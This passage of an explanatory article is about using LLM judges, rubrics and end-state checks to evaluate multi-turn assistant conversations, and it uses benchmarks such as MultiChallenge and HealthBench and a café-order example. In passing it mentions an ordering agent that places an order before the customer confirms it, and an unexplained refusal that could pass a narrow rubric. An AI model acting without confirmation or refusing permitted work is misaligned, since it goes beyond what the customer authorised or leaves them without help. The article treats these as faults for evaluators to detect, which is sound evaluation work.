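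*MELISSA* (2025) scores a conversation in segments and then uses human judgments to correct the scores. For example, if a judge tends to give a 4 where experts give a 3, the correction lowers its scores. On 100 technical interviews conducted by AI, the correction alone cut the error by over 50%. This suggests the judge could tell better interviews from worse ones but used the scale differently from the experts.

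GPT-4o mini with the correction outperformed Claude 3.5 without it, at roughly a tenth of the cost or less. This is good evidence for correcting scores but not for preferring the smaller model, since the larger one might also improve with a correction. An optional audit of the scores had mixed results and often made good scores worse.

Correcting the scale of a judge's scores can't make up for a fact the judge missed. If the judge gave a safe order and an unsafe one the same score, their scores will still be equal after the correction. Splitting the conversation into segments can also separate the fact from the mistake, as when the customer mentions the allergy in one segment and the assistant confirms the lattes in another.

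### MultiChallenge and questions written for one conversation

A person can write the relevant context into the judge's question so that the judge doesn't have to find it. *MultiChallenge* does this with a *conversation-specific rubric* for each of its 273 conversations, which average five turns and about 1,200 words. The table gives its four types of challenge and how often two kinds of judge agreed with experienced human raters.

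| Challenge | Conversations | What the last reply has to do | Agreement, raw conversation | Agreement, specific question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 69 | Follow a rule from the first message | 44% | 92% |
| Inference memory | 113 | Use a fact the user mentioned earlier | 38% | 95% |
| Reliable versioned editing | 41 | Find and edit the right earlier version | 32% | 95% |
| Self-coherence | 50 | Stay consistent with earlier replies | 31% | 94% |

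To create the conversations, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues had one model plan each one while another played the user and tried to make an assistant fail. The assistant was one of six leading models, chosen at random. If it made no suitable mistake within the turn limit, the system discarded the conversation. People then edited the rest and kept only those on which at least three of the six models failed.

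This selection lowers the six models' scores. If the replies used for selection also counted towards the scores, the six could not have averaged more than 50%, however good they were in ordinary conversations. They averaged about 23%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%. A later model with different weaknesses has an advantage over the six because nobody chose the conversations for its failures. The scores also don't measure how often assistants fail in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues acknowledge the bias, but point out that the open models they tested later still scored below the best two of the six.

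Overall, judges that received the raw conversation and general criteria for the type of challenge agreed with people 36% of the time. People passed only about 23% of the replies, so a judge that failed every reply without reading it would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. Even if all of the judges' agreement with people was on replies that people failed, the judges still passed more than half of those replies.

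These judges were GPT-4o and a Claude model of the time. GPT-4o passed only 12.5% of the test as an assistant. A model that overlooks a nut allergy when writing dessert recipes may well overlook it when judging another model's recipes.

When the judge saw the specific question and only the last reply, agreement was about 93%. The person who asked whether any of the recipes contains nuts already knew about the allergy, so the judge only has to check the ingredients. If the girlfriend were allergic to milk, the same recipes would come with a different question. Scoring the reply in isolation is therefore valid here, because the judge no longer receives identical inputs that deserve different verdicts.

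The more successful judges had both less to read and a more precise question. Giving a third group the full conversation and the precise question would have shown how much each difference contributed.

MT-Bench offers a similar example, in which GPT-4 solved maths questions before judging answers to them. It accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included its own solution as a reference answer.

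### The cost and limits of written questions

Trained people took an average of 73.6 minutes to finish each *MultiChallenge* item from a model's draft, or about 335 hours for the whole set. Without a draft, they took 154.4 minutes per item. These times include editing the conversation, so writing a question for an existing conversation should take less time.

A judge given a specific question can also miss a fault that the question's writer didn't foresee. The user in the dessert example asked for all the ingredients, but a reply that lists none, or that refuses to give any recipes, could pass a question only about nuts. It can also be unclear which answer means a pass. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues say that "yes" does, but "yes" to their question about nuts would mean a failure.

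They also left out conversations whose questions were too hard for the judges of the time. This made the scores more reliable but may have removed some of the most difficult cases.

The questions need maintenance too. In February 2026, Scale AI, the company behind the test, changed the judge to Gemini 2.5 Pro and revised 54 items, about a fifth of the set. Gupta and Siegel (2026) explain in *MultiChallenge Update* that the revision tightened questions and removed cases where several replies could reasonably be right. The judge's agreement with people rose by more than five percentage points over the previous set-up. A rise of that size from 93% would leave almost no disagreement, so the old set-up had probably become less reliable on newer replies.

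The top scores on Sirdeshmukh and colleagues' test are now 75.5% for Muse Spark, 71.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69.2% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The revision makes comparisons with the original scores inexact, but it is unlikely to explain the whole 34-point rise in the best score. In March 2026, when the best score was 65.7%, Gupta and Siegel wondered whether 66% might be a soft ceiling, but all three models now exceed it. Versioned editing was still the hardest challenge in their analysis, with an average score of about 38.5% and a best score of 57.5%.

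### Newer judges with whole transcripts

The 36% figure is out of date for the best judges reading a transcript. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), which tests spoken conversations between models, Claude Opus 5 read each whole transcript and answered a fixed question for each measure. Across 140 verdicts from 100 conversations, it agreed with the human experts' majority verdict 89.3% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed 85.0% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 77% to 88% of the time. Matching a majority is usually easier than matching one person, so these results don't show that Opus was more reliable than an expert.

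*ConvoDrift* (2026) reports similarly close agreement between Gemini 3 Flash and the human majority on whether the tone of a conversation changed, and in which direction. The Cohen's kappa scores were 0.89 and 0.93, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

In both studies, the judge was told exactly what to look for, whereas the judges given the raw conversation in *MultiChallenge* had to work out which earlier detail mattered. The newer results therefore support giving current judges a full transcript with a precise question. They are weaker evidence that a judge would notice an allergy without being told to look for one.

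### Rubrics on a larger scale

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 different criteria, or about ten per conversation. Models generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had described. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that the assistant answers the user's last message and GPT-4.1 checks the answer against each criterion. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum possible.

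Several criteria can catch more faults than a single yes-or-no question, but adding up their scores can hide a serious fault. If ten criteria carry equal weight, a reply that meets nine scores 90%, even if the tenth was to tell the user to call an ambulance. HealthBench also has a subset of 3,671 examples that uses 34 shared criteria, which several physicians validated, for critical behaviour such as emergency referrals. Reusing criteria saves writing new ones for each example and makes it easier to report dangerous omissions separately.

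Written criteria seem to make the choice of judge less important. Gosai and colleagues tested six judges on 1,712 gradings of spoken conversations, and each agreed with people at a kappa between 0.77 and 0.87. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, the judge agreed with people on 82.6% of verdicts, and people agreed with each other on 79.3%. But the people had read the judge's evidence, which may have influenced them.

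People also need a well-defined task, because a judge can't usefully be tested against labels that experts hardly agree on. In *DistressBench* (2026), clinicians graded assistants' replies to users in crisis. They agreed reasonably well when they applied a rubric to the final turn (kappa 0.64), but little better than chance when they labelled each turn of the same conversations (kappa about 0.03). The researchers therefore withdrew an analysis of how replies got worse from turn to turn.

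*DistressBench* also raises the question of whether an assistant should get credit for something it said earlier. Counting the whole conversation instead of only the final turn changed the results and helped some assistants more than others. If a café's assistant warned about milk three turns ago, the rubric should specify whether it has to repeat the warning before confirming the order.

### Checking the end state

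For some tasks, an evaluator can check the result directly. Gong and colleagues describe τ-bench, which tests agents by comparing the final state of a database with an annotated correct answer. A program could likewise check whether a café's system contains the right order. Once the test system and the correct answer exist, each check costs very little to run and doesn't depend on a judge's interpretation.

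This works only when the outcome is recorded and the acceptable results are known. An emotional support conversation has no database to inspect, so Gong and colleagues gave a judge the full transcript and a one-sentence description of the user's goal. Replacing Gemini with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge lowered average scores for empathy and two other subjective qualities by 11 to 13 points out of 100, but lowered the average goal satisfaction score by only 1.8. A clear goal may make judges more consistent, but the test covered only 46 conversations, and most satisfaction scores were high, which left less room for disagreement.

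An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) found that coding agents met all the requirements for what the code should do more often than they fully followed instructions about how to work. An ordering agent, for example, might place the right order before the customer confirms it. That agent would pass a check of the final order, so the evaluator also needs to inspect the sequence of actions.

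### Choosing a method for the coffee order

Suppose a customer sets a $15 limit, mentions a nut allergy, settles on two lattes and a plain croissant, and writes "Confirm my order". An evaluator writes a second version of the conversation in which the allergy is to milk.

In the first version, code can check that the system contains one order for two lattes and a plain croissant, at $12.50. It can also check in the log that the agent placed the order only after the customer confirmed it. In the second version, the check is that the agent has not placed the order yet. An agent that refused to help would pass that check too, so the evaluator adds a written question: "Does the reply warn the customer about milk in the order?" A judge can answer it from the last reply alone. Before relying on the judge, the evaluator should try it on replies with known verdicts, including a good warning, a plain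 confirmation and an unexplained refusal.

A second judge can read the whole transcript for faults that nobody foresaw, such as an invented claim that the croissant came from a nut-free kitchen. A person should review anything it flags before it affects the score, because some flags will be false alarms.

Written questions take a lot of time at scale. At *MultiChallenge*'s pace, 240 contrast pairs would take almost 300 hours, even if each pair took no longer than a single item. The evaluator should therefore use code wherever the order and the log are enough to determine the verdict.

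Nobody can write a question for every live conversation, so the café can instead store each order the agent proposes and have code compare the final order with the version the customer accepted. Because these conversations are short, a judge can also read the full transcript and answer a few standing questions, such as "Did the customer mention an allergy?" and "Does the order respect it?" A window or a summary would save little reading and might leave out the allergy. People should also read a random sample that includes unflagged conversations, since any missed defects would be in those.
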